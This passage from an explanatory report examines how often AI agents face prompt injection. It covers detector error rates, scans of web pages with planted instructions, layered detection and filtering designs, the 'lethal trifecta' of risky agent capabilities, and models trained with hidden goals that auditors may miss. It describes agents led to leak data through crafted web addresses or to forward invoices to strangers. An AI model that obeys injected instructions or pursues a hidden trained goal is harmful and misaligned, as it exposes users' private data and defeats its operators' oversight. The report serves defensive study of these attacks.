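$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If a detector with 90% recall flags 1% of prompts, the true share is about 1.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 0.11% at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Both cases produce the same number of flagged prompts, so the company can't tell them apart from that number alone. To estimate the false-positive rate *f*, it would have to check a random sample of its alarms by hand, and to estimate the recall *r* it would also have to check prompts that the detector passed.

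The trend is uncertain for the same reason. A fivefold rise to nearly 1% means the rate was about 0.2% in March. The rise could come from more attacks, a more sensitive detector, or customers connecting more agents and so sending longer texts through the detector. One attacker who retries hundreds of times also adds hundreds of detections.

Rojas-Carulla, in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, describes an analysis by the AI security company Lakera that covered both its customers' systems and Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people attack agents for fun. The combined data is useful for studying methods of attack, but it can't show what share of ordinary traffic is hostile, because the game's players attack on purpose.

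Scans of public web pages can be checked more carefully. In the scan by Khodayari and colleagues described earlier, the keyword search of one web archive produced 27,860 matches, and manual review confirmed 12,075 (43%) as injections. The matches came from 999 websites, but only 285 had a confirmed injection, so a count of flagged websites would have been 3.5 times the confirmed number.

The websites' own operators wrote 81% of the confirmed injections, while fewer than 2% came from user contributions such as comments. In the researchers' wider collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The researchers also tested such pages on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when given plain text. When the page kept its original structure, models did so between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time.

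Google searched the same kind of archive for common phrases, then had its Gemini model and finally people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions to keep AI systems away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated.

Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The company gives no counts, so the rise could reflect a small number of pages. These archives also leave out private email and most social media, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant instructions.

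### What companies run

Many deployed systems screen every tool output with a fast filter and send only the flagged ones to a slower check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, and a detector built on a language model takes about a second per item. If such a detector checked 50 tool outputs one after another, it would add about 50 seconds to a run. With a filter that flags 5% of them, the average delay would be about 2.5 seconds.

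For other risks, placing probes before larger classifiers has reduced computation by more than a factor of ten, as in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. That system refused 0.05% of real traffic, but it detects dangerous weapons information, so the rate doesn't indicate how often an injection probe would raise an alarm on an office agent's emails and files.

A first filter saves money but limits what the whole system can catch. Bayoumi and colleagues at first applied their defence only to prompts that a classifier had marked as risky. The classifier marked 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers removed the filter and accepted the cost of defending every request. A company that keeps a filter needs to set its threshold low enough to flag most attacks, then rely on the second check to remove the false alarms.

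Companies also combine detection with other measures. Google (2025) describes a layered design for Gemini that includes training the model to resist attacks and using separate models to detect malicious instructions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that companies need to keep working on injection because both the attacks and the agents keep changing.

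The Frontier Model Forum also describes detectors that inspect an agent's written reasoning for signs of injection, and systems that stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already public. The second measure blocks a common way of stealing data, in which the agent opens an address containing the stolen text. It would not by itself stop a user from clicking a link like the one in the Slack case.

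#### Advice on limiting the damage

The Forum's brief also recommends limiting what an undetected attack can achieve. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The GitHub agent had all three. Restricting an email assistant to approved recipients limits the third, so an injection has fewer ways to send invoices to a stranger. The brief also suggests asking a person to approve high-stakes actions, but warns that users may approve these requests without reading them.

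These limits can fail too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel said attacks have worked on agents with only two of the three properties. In some cases, a list of approved commands even helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run what the attack needed. He recommended monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, automatic ways to stop them, and short-lived credentials that limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

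### Hidden goals in real use

The incidents described above are all prompt injections. They give little indication of how often someone has trained a hidden goal into an agent's model, because a hidden goal is much less likely to become public. A stranger can find an injection's text on a web page or in an email, but a hidden goal is in the model's weights, which outsiders often can't inspect.

Even after a harmful action, the victim may not identify the cause. A company that discovers its assistant has forwarded invoices to a stranger could easily blame an injection or an ordinary error, and it would need the kind of reruns described earlier to rule those out. If it did trace the action to training, it might prefer to replace the model quietly, especially if publicity would alarm its customers.

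An absence of public reports would be weak evidence that deployed agents have no hidden goals. If 20 deployed agents had hidden goals, and each had an independent 5% chance that someone would discover and publish this, there would still be a 36% chance of no reports. The true chance of discovery is unknown and could be lower.

Providers of fine-tuning services could find some hidden goals before release, since they hold the training data. But Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed about half of the attacks in its test, so a model may have a hidden goal even if the provider finds none.
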